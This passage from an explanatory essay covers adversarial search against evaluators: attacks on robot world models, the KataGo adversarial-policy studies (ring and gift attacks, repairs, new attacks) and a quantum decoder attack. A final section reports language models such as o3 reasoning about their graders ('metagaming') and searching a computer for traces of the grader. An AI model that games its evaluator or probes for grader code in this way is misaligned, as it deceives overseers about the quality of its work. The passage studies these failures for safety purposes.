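An attacker who has the world model's internal settings can calculate what will mislead it, whereas none of the searches above was aimed at finding errors. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of attack on several models, including two that Tian and colleagues used. The attacks make small changes to the camera images so that the model misjudges either where the robot is or what its actions will do. A planner that relies on the model then makes good plans for the wrong situation. The plant's check had a similar problem when it started from a falsely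 calibrated gauge. The paper considers an outside attacker rather than the planner itself, but its results show how little search is necessary for someone who can inspect the model.

The most thorough experiments on targeted search come from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and now plays far better than any human. It searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning.

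In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network without limit but couldn't read its weights.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker used 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ends the game. They then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

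They repeated the training against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The table gives its results against the original KataGo. "Positions" is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
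| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo already plays well beyond human level when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining 10 million can take over an hour. More search helps the defender, but it relies on the same network that misjudges the rings. In most games KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until the move before it lost the ring.

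The attacker needed little search. It did best when it examined between 128 and 600 positions per move, and examining more didn't help.

### What ordinary strong play had missed

The attackers are bad enough at Go that amateurs beat them. They beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions that it misevaluates, and those positions almost never arise between good players.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attacks, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness. KataGo's own training, equivalent to more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, hadn't removed them either. In self-play, both sides wrongly evaluate the same rings as safe, so attacking them appears to gain nothing and training doesn't correct the error.

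A human contest shows how far strong play alone can get. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that most professionals win only about 10% of games against another top program, FineArt, with the same head start. Shin did use some knowledge of the opponent. In the second game, Shin played from memory a long corner sequence in which KataGo predicted a human would go wrong.

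Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the attacks, copied the ring strategy by hand. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on a public server, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat almost anyone. Knowing one error therefore let Pelrine overcome a nine-stone handicap against the kind of program that players relying on ordinary strength needed a head start to beat.

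The weakness seems to have lasted. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senselessly, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

For the plant, the closest match to the Go experiments is a planner trained for a long time against a frozen check. But a weak Go player can beat KataGo only if KataGo makes a mistake, so training rewarded the player only for those mistakes, whereas the plant's planner is also rewarded for schedules that are productive and safe. The Go results show that targeted search can find mistakes in a system that performs extremely well on average, but they don't show that every planner will search for them.

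### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one graphics processor. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against the new version, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

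This is the test suggested earlier for telling a learned tendency from explicit knowledge of a flaw. The attacker seems to have had only a tendency, since after the repair it kept playing the old strategy until further training changed it, rather than switching to another weakness. It also won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program. Pelrine understood the trick explicitly enough to explain it in words, and used it to beat Leela Zero as well.

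Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had continued to train it on hand-picked ring positions. Tseng and colleagues themselves put another copy through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning. They also built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was to blame. New attacks beat all three:

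| Defended program | New attack | Positions per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, freshly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

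In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and then a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking stones back. Training on rings couldn't have prepared KataGo for this. The other attacks are more worrying in a way, because they all use rings. People can hardly tell these variants apart and find them equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

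The defenses did help. The attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work. The fresh attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions, but 4% when it examined 4,096. Each defender in the nine-round series also quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually provide an adequate defense.

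Others have tried to repair the network itself. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two kinds of network and greatly reduced the success rate of the ring attack, which had averaged 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this type as more robust but still vulnerable. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots continued through 2025.

The same thing happens outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After a repair, successful attacks at the weakest point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker trained from scratch found another weak point.

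For the plant, this suggests that correcting each false pass when it is found protects well against a planner that has stopped learning. If the owner then trains the planner against the corrected check, the planner may find another false pass. A learned world model trained on a few hundred corrected schedules would learn about those schedules, but not necessarily about the physics behind them. Equations that include the missing physics would be a better repair, since they correct every schedule to which the physics applies.

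### Language models that reason about their graders

CEM has no representation of the errors it exploits, and the Go attackers seem to have learned only a tendency to play in ways that exploit their opponent's errors. Language models can also write out a hypothesis about what is evaluating them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful work. It counts more "metagaming", which means reasoning about the evaluation instead of the task, in the late version than in the early one. The paper notes that this matches Schoen and Nitishinskaya's (2026) finding that metagaming increased over a capabilities-focused training run for o3.

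Some of the models also acted on these thoughts. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, where the models could run commands on a computer, they searched for traces of the grader in about a quarter to a third of the samples. The late o3 version did so more often. The newer GPT-5.5 had a lower overall rate of metagaming than the late o3 version, so progress doesn't inevitably lead to more of it.

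This is much more direct evidence of explicit representation than anything in the planning or Go experiments. A model that writes about what an evaluation might be testing has an idea of the grader as separate from the task. But it may look for traces without knowing of any error in the grader. The written reasoning tends to be long and to switch between competing guesses about what the evaluation is testing, so a model could also act on a wrong guess.

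Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an uncertain way to find out what drives it, so the paper measures reward-seeking without relying on the model's thoughts or on counts of odd actions. An owner who saw no mention of the check in a planner's reasoning couldn't conclude that the planner had no information about it.

In the plant, a planner that can run commands and tends to look for its grader might find the world model's code on the same computer and read its mistake about repeated valve commands. Running the check on a separate machine would prevent this, though the planner could still learn a little from each verdict.
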